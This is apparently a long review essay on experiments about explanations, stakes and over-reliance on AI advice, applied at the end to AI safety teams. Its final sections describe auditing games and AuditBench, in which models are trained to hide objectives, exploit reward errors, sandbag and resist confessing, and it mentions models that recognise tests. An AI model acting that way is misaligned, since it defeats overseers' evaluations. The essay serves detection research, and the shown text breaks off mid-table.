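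Adding explanations to the score made no statistically significant difference to regret, accuracy or escalations. Decisions took about 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter, both statistically significant increases. However, the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of was over 10 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone.

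The times include the assumed 600 seconds for every escalated purchase. Without those seconds, the analysts themselves spent about 38 seconds on a purchase with the score alone (51.3 − 0.022 × 600) and between 42 and 49 seconds with explanations. The slowdown with explanations came partly from reading time and partly from a few extra escalations. The score appeared to save 28 seconds per purchase, but about 22 of those came from fewer escalations, so they depend on the researchers' guess about how long senior colleagues take.

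Analysts had the highest accuracy and the highest regret with LIME. The high regret may be due to the purchases they reviewed rather than to LIME drawing their attention away from the most expensive frauds. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* and calculated the regret of the merchant's AI on its own. It was 16.4% for the purchases in the LIME condition and between 10.2% and 13.3% for those in the other three conditions they examined. The LIME purchases therefore seem to have been harder to judge or more expensive to get wrong, regardless of the explanations. Random assignment usually keeps such imbalances small, but regret is more vulnerable to them because it gives expensive purchases more weight.

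### What the placebos added

Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed the analysts two kinds of placebo explanation, in the same format as the real ones, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. One kind listed features picked at random, and the other listed details irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

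The placebos would have shown whether the content of the real explanations was responsible for any improvement in decisions. Since there was no measurable improvement, the placebos were more useful for interpreting the analysts' confidence. With placebos, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and less confident than with real explanations. They also rated the available information much lower than when they had only the purchase data, although they could still see all of that data. So they noticed that the placebos were poor, and something in the content of the real explanations must have raised their confidence. This is a better result for the explanations than if any list of six features had reassured the analysts, but the merchant doesn't benefit from more confident analysts unless their decisions also improve.

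Despite their doubts, the analysts escalated fewer purchases with placebos (1.2% and 1.6%) than in any other condition.

Decisions took less time with random features than with TreeSHAP. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, because TreeSHAP came first and the placebos came last. But excluding time for escalations, the analysts spent 49 seconds per purchase with random features and 53 with irrelevant ones, at least as long as with any real explanation, so they don't seem to have ignored what was on the screen. Some of the slowdown may come from having more to read.

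### Which result reversed

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from that of the 2021 experiment, but this overstates how much the results for explanations differ. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in correctness between decisions made with explanations and those made with the score alone. The main new evidence against explanations is that analysts took longer when they had them, a difference that wasn't significant in 2021.

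The effect of the score itself did reverse, from lowering the analysts' accuracy by 11 points in 2021 to raising it by almost 6 in the later experiment. A merchant deciding whether to show analysts the score would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two experiments, even though the same people took part in both.

The change in the fraud rate can't explain this on its own. We can check by taking the shares of frauds caught and legitimate purchases blocked in 2021 and calculating what accuracy they would have produced at a 15% fraud rate:

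accuracy = 0.15 × (share of frauds caught) + 0.85 × (1 − share of legitimate purchases blocked).

The last column below also applies the merchant's costs, as if every purchase had the same value.

| Information shown in 2021 | Accuracy at 50% fraud (reported) | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| AI's score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
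| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |

Even at 15% fraud, the score would have reduced accuracy. Either the analysts used the score differently in the later experiment, perhaps because they had more practice or could escalate difficult purchases, or the 2021 result was partly chance.

But the fraud rate does change how explanations compare with no AI at all. In the reported results, the analysts did best on their own. At 15% fraud, the same behaviour would have meant they did better with any of the three explanations than alone, because with explanations they blocked fewer legitimate purchases, which are the large majority at that rate. When decisions are scored by money instead of accuracy, this advantage nearly disappears, and analysts do about as well alone as with SHAP or LIME. The recommendation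 would therefore have depended on which of these three defensible scoring methods was used.

This calculation assumes that people catch the same share of frauds whatever the fraud rate, which is doubtful. With only the purchase data, the same analysts caught 36% of frauds in 2021 and 49% in the later experiment. Reweighting can show that a published ranking is fragile, but it can't replace an experiment under the right conditions.

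### How often the AI is wrong

A similar calculation works for the AI's error rate, which experimenters often set higher than it would be at work so that there are enough errors to study. In the online food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, examples gained 15 points over lists of ingredients when the AI was wrong and lost 3 when it was right, so they led only if the AI erred in more than about one case in six. If *e* is the AI's error rate and accepting a wrong answer costs *c* times as much as rejecting a right one, examples cost less overall when

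*c* × 15 × *e* > 3 × (1 − *e*).

| AI's error rate | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with ingredients | Examples cost less if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.6 |
| 16.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 1 |
| 5% | 77.3% | 79.4% | 3.8 |
| 2% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 9.8 |

At an error rate of 2%, ingredient-style explanations look better by almost 3 points. Examples are still preferable if missing an AI error is at least ten times as bad as rejecting good advice. A safety team might well put the ratio higher than that. An online shop that uses an AI to sort photographs might put it near one, and would then be right to choose ingredient-style explanations.

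The figures only illustrate the method, since the 3-point loss was not statistically significant. People might also look less carefully for errors when they rarely come across one, which would change the 15-point gain. To apply the method, readers need separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, not just an overall accuracy figure.

### Why the explanations may not have helped

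The explanations might have failed to help the fraud analysts because they contained nothing useful, or because the analysts couldn't take in what was useful. To find out which, Martin and colleagues trained machine-learning models to do the analysts' job, using Chen and colleagues' method of simulated participants. Each model learned from 1,000 purchases and then judged the 500 that the analysts had reviewed in the matching condition.

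The model trained without explanations had a regret of 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for TreeInterpreter, 8.1% for TreeSHAP and 10.3% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant. Because the conditions contained different purchases, it is fairer to compare each trained model with the merchant's own AI on the same purchases. The model without explanations reduced regret by 27% relative to that AI, and the models with explanations reduced it by 26% to 37%. The explanations seem to have added little information, although a sample this small could hide a modest benefit.

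This isn't surprising, because the explanation methods calculate their output from the purchase data and the merchant's AI, so they have no separate evidence of fraud. They can help by directing someone to the right detail among more than a hundred. That adds little for a trained model, which can process all of those details at once, but a person under time pressure needs the direction, so the simulation can't rule out a benefit for people.

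The content of the explanations also raises doubts. In the 2021 experiment, the three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53% of their listed features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%. One feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations, so an analyst would learn little from it about any particular purchase.

It may also have mattered that the merchant's screen added the explanations to everything the analysts normally read. Martin and colleagues also trained models on only the score and the six features in the explanation. For TreeInterpreter, regret hardly changed (7.2% against 7.1%), while for LIME it rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. An explanation that adds reading time when shown with the full record might save time if it replaced most of that record. In interviews after Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment,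 the analysts asked for a screen that used explanations to direct them to the relevant information.

Nobody has tested such a screen with the analysts, and six features may be too few for them to dismiss a suspicion, even if they are enough to raise one. When the analysts later rated the importance of features for Martin and colleagues, they considered almost everything somewhat relevant to showing that a purchase was legitimate.

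### What three analysts can show

Martin and colleagues found no measurable benefit from TreeSHAP, but their results don't rule out a benefit that a merchant would gladly pay for. Their 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret run from 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and from 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. If we treat the two conditions as independent, TreeSHAP could have lowered regret by as much as 2.4 points or raised it by as much as 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would save about a quarter of the money lost to wrong decisions, though the results give no reason to expect it.

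The experiment also had only three participants. They were all the analysts available for this merchant's purchases, so they are the right people to study for a decision about this merchant's screen, but they are a very small sample for conclusions about anyone else. The extra time remained when Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed for each analyst's usual speed and the value of the purchases, so one slow analyst didn't create the result. This check can't show how a fourth analyst would respond to explanations, let alone someone in another profession.

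The order of the conditions is a more serious problem. All three analysts worked first without AI, then with the score, then with the real explanations and finally with the placebos. The share of purchases they approved rose from 71.7% in the first condition to 80.8% with the score and about 86% with the placebos. They may have been responding to the different screens, but they may equally have realised over time that most of the purchases were legitimate, or grown tired of looking for fraud. If they simply approved more purchases as time went on, that would by itself reduce the share of frauds caught in the later conditions, and could make explanations look worse than they are. It might also explain some of the improvement in accuracy that seemed to come from the score.

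The extra reading time could also shrink with practice. If the analysts divided the purchases equally, each spent only about two hours with each kind of explanation. They got no feedback on their decisions, which they described in the interviews as an important difference from their normal work, where they learn from their mistakes. They were also reviewing old purchases, so their decisions could not block a customer's purchase or lose the merchant money.

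From one experiment to the next, Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the choice of actions and the sample size together, and the analysts gained experience. Only the effect of changing the measure can be separated from the rest, because the researchers reported accuracy as well as regret. It is impossible to tell from these two experiments, for example, whether the score performed better because analysts had the option to escalate.

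## Checking the stakes: laboratory decisions and decisions with consequences

The fraud analysts' decisions had no real consequences. Researchers can give participants more reason to care about mistakes, but experiments that tried this have had conflicting results on whether it makes people follow an AI's wrong advice more or less often.

### Four kinds of stakes

Online studies can easily tie pay to accuracy. A participant earns a few cents for a right answer or loses them for a wrong one, and only she bears the loss.

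Researchers can tell participants a frightening story, for instance that a patient will die if they miss the disease. Participants know that nobody is ill, so the story works only if they imagine that the consequences are real.

A decision can harm someone other than the person who makes it. A child-protection worker who dismisses a report of abuse, for example, doesn't get hurt and may never learn what happened to the child.

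Accountability means that an employer, a court or the public can demand reasons for a decision and punish the person who made it. This doesn't always favour the right decision, because someone who expects blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Following an approved tool can be easier to defend than overruling it.

For a safety team, the stakes are mostly harm to others and being held accountable. Its members usually earn the same salary whether or not they were right about a particular model. The experiments that deliberately vary the stakes, however, rely on small payments, sometimes with a story added.

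### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they would gain by being right, and accept its answer when checking isn't worth the trouble. They put this in words, but a simple version in symbols is that a person checks when

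*q* × *s* × *L* > *k*.

Here *q* is how likely she thinks the AI is to be wrong, *s* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* is the harm the error would do her, and *k* is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers *k* or raises *s*. Higher stakes raise *L*, so they should reduce over-reliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people from Prolific. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was usually right suggested one. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and the path ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which take much longer to solve unaided, but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. Written directions ("left, up, right") are harder to check against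 a maze, and people who got them followed more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never followed a wrong suggestion.

One experiment varied the stakes by paying each of 114 people 1 cent per correct answer on half of a set of large mazes and 50 cents on the other half. They over-relied less at the higher rate, by 0.93 on the scale of the statistical model (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). The highlighted path reduced over-reliance by 2.47 in a similar model, so making errors easier to see seems to have mattered more than raising the pay fiftyfold.

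The lower bonus rate gave participants almost no reason to check the AI. According to the description of the design, the AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes. If checking always revealed the error, it would earn a participant an average of 0.25 cents per maze at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one. At the base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a participant would earn those amounts in less than one second and about 38 seconds. The experiment therefore compares a negligible incentive with a modest one, and doesn't test what happens when someone's career or other people's lives are at risk. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to high-stakes work.

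They also combine people with and without explanations when reporting the effect of pay, so we can't tell whether the explanations became more useful as the stakes rose. Anyone who followed the highlighted path carefully could see the AI's error, so *s* was close to 1. If people have no good way to find the error, the account gives much less reason to expect higher stakes to help.

### A bigger bonus and a deadlier disease

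Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Participants from Prolific looked at pictures of invented creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had an invented bone disease, which meant finding at least two symptoms. They judged 40 pictures alone and then the same 40 with an AI's recommendation, which was right on 28 of them. Johnson analysed 52 people. The 24 in the low-stakes group could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The 28 in the raised-stakes group could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment. (In the end, Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50.)

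With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each decision but was no more accurate, and it followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often (*r* = 0.27). Johnson had predicted higher accuracy and less over-reliance.

An effect of this size among 52 people is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Johnson compared the groups on several measures. One of them, relative self-reliance (how often people kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong), was lower in the raised-stakes group, with a median of 0.33 against 0.42, but the difference just missed significance (*p* = 0.054). The extra deliberation is also uncertain. Johnson reports it as significant with a standardised difference of 0.44, but in groups of this size that difference would normally give a *p*-value of about 0.12, so either the significance or the size of the difference may be misreported.

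The groups also differed in the accuracy they needed to earn a bonus. The £1.50 low-stakes bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%, while the £4.50 raised-stakes bonus shrank below 90% and disappeared at 75%. If each bonus shrank steadily between those thresholds, someone who accepted every recommendation, and so was right 70% of the time, would have earned £1.00 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the raised-stakes group. One more correct answer would have added 25p in the low-stakes group but still nothing in the other. At 80% accuracy, a low-stakes participant would already have had the full bonus, while each further correct answer would have earned a raised-stakes participant 75p. Participants who doubted that they could reach 75% therefore had little financial reason to try harder for the larger bonus. They may have deferred to the AI because the target seemed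 out of reach rather than because the stakes were higher.

Both groups gave the task's importance a median rating of 5 out of 5, and their ratings did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.69). Because the raised-stakes group's median could not have been higher, these ratings can't establish whether the stakes felt different. The low-stakes group may have taken the task just as seriously.

In Johnson's low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that someone stuck with a correct answer when the AI was wrong (odds ratio 3.09). Raised stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, which gives 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1 and suggests that extra time no longer helped. Johnson describes people under raised stakes as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but there is no sign in these figures that extra time did harm.

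Participants saw the AI's recommendations without explanations. Johnson suggests they may have deferred because they found it hard to confirm their own judgement. An explanation that pointed to the symptoms might have made confirming it easier, or it might have made the wrong recommendations more convincing.

### Losing pay, with and without explanations

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both stakes and explanations. They asked 302 people from Prolific to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right about 55% of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. They earned $0.50 for each correct answer and, on some reviews, also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. One group saw no explanation, another saw LIME highlight the words behind the AI's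 verdict, and a third read ChatGPT's written justification for the verdict.

When participants could lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Relative self-reliance fell by 6% without explanations and by 8% with the written justifications, but stayed the same with LIME.

This is a reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that a comparison of explanations made at low stakes will hold at higher stakes. Each participant judged eight reviews under each payment rule, and the AI was wrong on four of the eight. Someone who is right about half the time would start with the correct answer on only about two of those four, so each person's self-reliance score is based on very few decisions. The written justifications also had no connection to how the AI reached its verdict, since ChatGPT could have defended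 either answer. The result for them may therefore not apply to explanations that describe the AI.

Participants also had little to gain from extra effort, because people who can barely tell a fake review from a genuine one won't catch many of the AI's errors by thinking for longer. A 30-second limit was more clearly harmful than the threat of losing money, although participants used only about 20 seconds. A study that raises the stakes by imposing a deadline may therefore be measuring the effect of time pressure.

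### Paying people to admit that they don't know

In most of these experiments, participants had to choose an answer, but professionals can often report that the evidence is inconclusive. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave participants this option. Across five experiments, 3,132 people from Prolific answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

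Three of the experiments varied whether AI advice was available and whether participants had money at stake. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer. In the first experiment, they were told this rule once, and advice was available on request. In the second, they were reminded of the rule at every question, and in the third, the advice also appeared automatically.

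| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers withheld** | | | | |
| Rule stated once (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Rule repeated (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Rule repeated, advice automatic (853 people) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Correct answers** | | | | |
| Rule stated once | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Rule repeated | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
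| Rule repeated, advice automatic | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, and the stakes restored only a few of them. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the stakes would have less effect on withholding when advice was available, but none of the three experiments detected such an interaction. This result depends partly on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. In the second experiment, the stakes increased withholding by similar amounts, 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, but this meant that withholding rose by about a quarter without AI and roughly quadrupled with it.

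The first experiment showed no interaction between stakes and AI advice for accuracy, but the other two did (*p* = 0.026 and 0.011). With AI advice, the stakes raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments. Without it, they raised the share by 6 points in the first experiment and not at all in the others. People with access to the AI seem to have improved partly by using it less. In the second experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it wasn't.

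Only the first experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, and it found an interaction there too (*p* = 0.006). The stakes raised confidence from 29.6 to 37.7 without AI. With AI, confidence was far higher and hardly changed (75.9 to 73.5).

The confidence ratings help explain why people kept answering when it cost them money. Under this payment rule, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more likely right than wrong. In the second experiment, participants with both AI and stakes got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question and would have done better to withhold every answer. But if we read a confidence of 73.5 as a 73.5% chance of being right, they would have expected to gain almost 5 cents. In the cost-benefit account, *q* was too low. People who don't suspect that the AI is wrong have little reason to check it,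 even if an error would be expensive.

We also can't call the participants' decisions unreasonable, since nobody had told them the AI was nearly always wrong. Answering more often could be sensible with an AI that is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people would give up "I don't know" to the same degree in that case. Participants also saw the AI's answer without any information about its reliability. An explanation that showed the AI was guessing might have raised *q* more than a few cents did.

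### Professionals with real cases

Field experiments can study decisions that could harm others and for which people are held accountable, conditions that are hard to create in a laboratory. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), one of the largest, studied child-protection teams in a Colorado county for 17 months. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20. An algorithm calculated it from the family's past contact with social services to predict whether the child would be placed in foster care within two years.

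Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of cases. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The teams didn't simply investigate children with high scores more often. Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That estimate rests on a statistical reconstruction, because leaving the decisions to the algorithm was neither legal nor practical.

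The teams knew what kind of information went into the score but got no explanation of why it was high or low for a particular child. They also had the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use, so they had independent grounds for disagreeing with the score. Laboratory participants often lack such grounds. The teams had to reach a unanimous decision after discussing the case, and faced no professional penalty for ignoring the tool. The benefit may depend on these conditions as much as on the stakes.

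In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) studied how counsellors at a European public employment agency assessed newly registered job seekers' risk of long-term unemployment. An algorithm proposed a low, medium or high risk, which the counsellor could accept or change. At three job centres, chosen at random from six, counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP identified as most important. These counsellors became relatively more confident in their final assessment when the features matched what they already believed to cause unemployment. The researchers inferred those beliefs from the counsellors' own assessments.

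Professionals working with real cases therefore still took agreement with their own views as support for a prediction. Wan and colleagues argue that this can bias decisions, but higher confidence doesn't by itself show that the assessments got worse. Each group had only three job centres, so differences between offices could also have affected the comparison, though the researchers consider this highly unlikely.

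A third field experiment did measure performance. For *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) worked with a fashion company, which MIT Sloan identifies as Tapestry, the owner of Coach. Employees decided how many products to send to each store with advice from either an algorithm they could interpret or one that performed similarly but that they couldn't interpret. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more advice from the algorithm they couldn't interpret and made better decisions with it.

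DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, 10 of whom made these decisions, and concluded that people who could see how an algorithm worked sometimes rejected good advice because they overestimated their own understanding. But respected coworkers had helped to develop and test the algorithm that employees couldn't interpret, which may have made employees more willing to trust it. The experiment also compares two algorithms, so it doesn't show the effect of adding an explanation to the output of one.

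None of these three experiments varied the stakes, so they show how professionals used algorithmic advice when their decisions had consequences, but not whether the same people would have used it differently in an exercise. To test that, researchers would have to give comparable professionals the same cases and tell only some of them that their decisions would count. Even studies of courtroom decisions are often narrow. Grimon and Mills point out that a 2023 evaluation by Imai and colleagues involved a single judge.

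### Whether higher stakes reduce over-reliance

It is unknown whether higher stakes would increase or reduce over-reliance in a safety team. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the mazes and led people to use a bad adviser less in the film questions. But it was associated with more over-reliance in Johnson's experiment, and Haduong and Smith found that the threat of losing money made people who saw no explanation give up more of their correct answers.

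The cost-benefit account is consistent with most of these results. Extra effort helps when the error is visible, as in the mazes, and does little when people can hardly judge the case, as with the hotel reviews. However, the account doesn't predict that higher stakes would increase over-reliance, so any such increase would need another explanation, such as anxiety or a wish to share responsibility with the AI. The experiments also differ in their tasks, payments and AI error rates, so the visibility of errors is only one possible reason for their different results.

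The evidence on accountability is also divided. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people accountable for their accuracy relied less on an automated aid. Haduong and Smith cite a survey by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility led managers to make worse use of AI advice, although the managers were only describing what they would do. What people are accountable for may matter. Analysts who have to justify each conclusion have a reason to look for errors, but if they have to justify every departure from the tool's verdict, they have a reason to accept it.

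A low-stakes study therefore doesn't necessarily show the worst case. Professionals may well take longer over each decision when the stakes are high, but that will only help if they suspect the AI could be wrong and have some way of finding out.

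## Applying the checks to professional safety teams

A safety team's work differs from a typical XAI study in more than its stakes. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly assigned safety professionals to work with or without an interpretability tool, though an AI company may have run one internally. The closest evidence comes from studies of data scientists, teams that searched for planted flaws, and AI agents that did this search instead of people.

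### How the work compares

| | Typical XAI user study | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge one case, or predict one output | Search a whole model for a flaw of unknown form |
| Tool | Feature attributions or similar examples, for a small classifier | Readings of a language model's internals, alongside prompting and transcripts |
| People | Mostly crowdworkers | Specialists in AI models |
| Time | Minutes, or an hour or two | Days or weeks |
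| Feedback | Often none, though the researchers know every answer | Often none, and a missed flaw can stay hidden for a long time |
| Base rate | The AI is often wrong on a quarter to a half of the cases | Unknown, and possibly very low |
| Cost of an error | Nothing, or a small part of the pay | Harm to other people, with a missed flaw usually worse than a false alarm |
| Judgement | Individual | Group |
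| Behaviour under test | The AI behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it | The model may recognise a test and behave differently |

The middle column describes the most common design, but some studies come closer to safety work. The fraud analysts, for instance, were professionals working at a realistic base rate, but they judged purchases one at a time.

Earlier user studies are limited in what they can show because the tools have changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that sparse autoencoders were working on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. User studies from before then tested other tools on other models.

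The newer tools are also harder to check. A heatmap on a circuit board points to a spot that a worker can inspect. The label on a sparse autoencoder's feature may be wrong, and an activation oracle's answer is itself the output of an AI. An analyst therefore has to judge the tool's reliability as well as the model, often with nothing to compare the tool's output against.

The case in the last row of the table is a major reason to use such tools. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 used readings of the models' internals to check whether the model had recognised a test without saying so. Nobody knows whether it had in such cases, and the reports hedge most of their examples.

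### Data scientists and planted problems

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how 11 data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a GAM and its charts, and five had SHAP charts for a different type of model. The researchers built in six problems that other data scientists had described in interviews as common in their work. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions jump at 38.

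Participants answered a question related to each of the six problems. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Even so, participants identified only 2.5 problems on average, while rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would suit the present, and eight saw that 20 misclassified people were too few to suggest improvements. They could reach both answers without spotting anything odd in the data. The other four problems required them to spot something odd, and they did so in only 11 of 44 chances. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

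Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust these tools. But everyone in the exercise had a tool, so we can't tell whether participants would have found more problems without one. The result does show that trained people with a standard tool can miss ordinary faults and still feel confident.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names swapped, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident in the explanations and no less likely to call the model ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model better than neutral.

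Participants had some excuse for blaming the model instead of the charts. A strange list of important features may accurately describe a strange model, and participants, unlike a safety team, could not run their own tests to find out. It is more worrying that participants' doubts about the model weren't reflected in their advice on whether to use it, since giving that advice is part of a safety team's job.

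### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much it matters whether people know what kind of flaw to look for. To teach a model a shortcut, such as recognising an X-ray's category from a hospital tag, they added the tag to every training image of one category. They counted the model as flawed if adding the tag to other images made it switch to that category more than 85% of the time.

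In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed image classifiers from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to recommend each for deployment. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three types. SmoothGrad is a saliency map averaged over slightly altered copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the model's answer. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's answer. The table gives the median ratings.

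| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: flawed model | Told: sound model | Told: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who hadn't heard about the shortcuts, because none led them to reject the flawed model. Only people who knew about the shortcuts and had TCAV gave the model a median rating below 3.

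This standard may be too strict for a safety team. Among people who didn't know about the shortcuts, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations gave both a median of 4. A doubt that falls short of rejection can still be useful to a team that has weeks to investigate it. But medians on a five-point scale are crude, and a lower rating doesn't show that anyone had noticed the shortcut. Influence functions were less promising, because people who used them gave the same lukewarm rating whether or not the model was flawed.

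Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Another 52 had no familiarity with the field. The experiment therefore can't show how a group of only specialists would perform.

The researchers also tested the explanations without participants, by measuring how closely a saliency map resembled one that highlighted only the hospital tag. Two random images score close to 0, and two identical images score 1. On X-rays of hands, four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the model relied on the tag. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when the model ignored it, so an analyst who saw the tag highlighted could easily raise a false alarm. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the scores were at most 0.21 even for models that relied on it.

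The dispute over these methods isn't settled. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) directly counters *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*, with a subtitle claiming that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation method on this ability. A good score would show that an explanation contains a trace of the flaw, but not that a person would notice it.

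A safety team falls between the two groups in the user study. Its members know that models can have hidden flaws, and they have a list of the kinds found before. If a flaw is of a kind on that list, the results for people who knew about the shortcuts are the better guide, but if it is of a new kind, the team is closer to the people who didn't know about them.

### Teams that hunt for planted flaws

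Auditing games, in which investigators look for a flaw that other researchers have planted in a model, are closer to safety work than either of these studies. For a game in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the way its training scored answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

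The game shows that people with auditing tools can uncover a flaw that a model is trained to hide, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often they would. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to show which tools helped, because the effects of the tools can't be separated from differences in skill.

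In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The game shows how a professional safety team might divide its work. Of the five investigators in the final round, one led the transcript reading and model prompting, another led the work with probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers), and a third led the attempts to expose sandbagging by training the models further.

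Sheshadri and colleagues note that the models' inputs and outputs alone weren't enough to identify the sandbagging models. Ordinary testing was therefore least effective when the model's behaviour under test was misleading. This supports the argument for looking at internals or retraining a model, but it doesn't show that any particular tool for doing so works.

### AI agents as auditors

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because skilled auditors are scarce and nobody can replay a game after learning the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to replace the teams with AI agents.

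*AuditBench* is a large test of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One had the model imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

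The auditor was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI judged at least one guess correct. The auditor completed 16 runs for every model and tool. The table shows some of the results.

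| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
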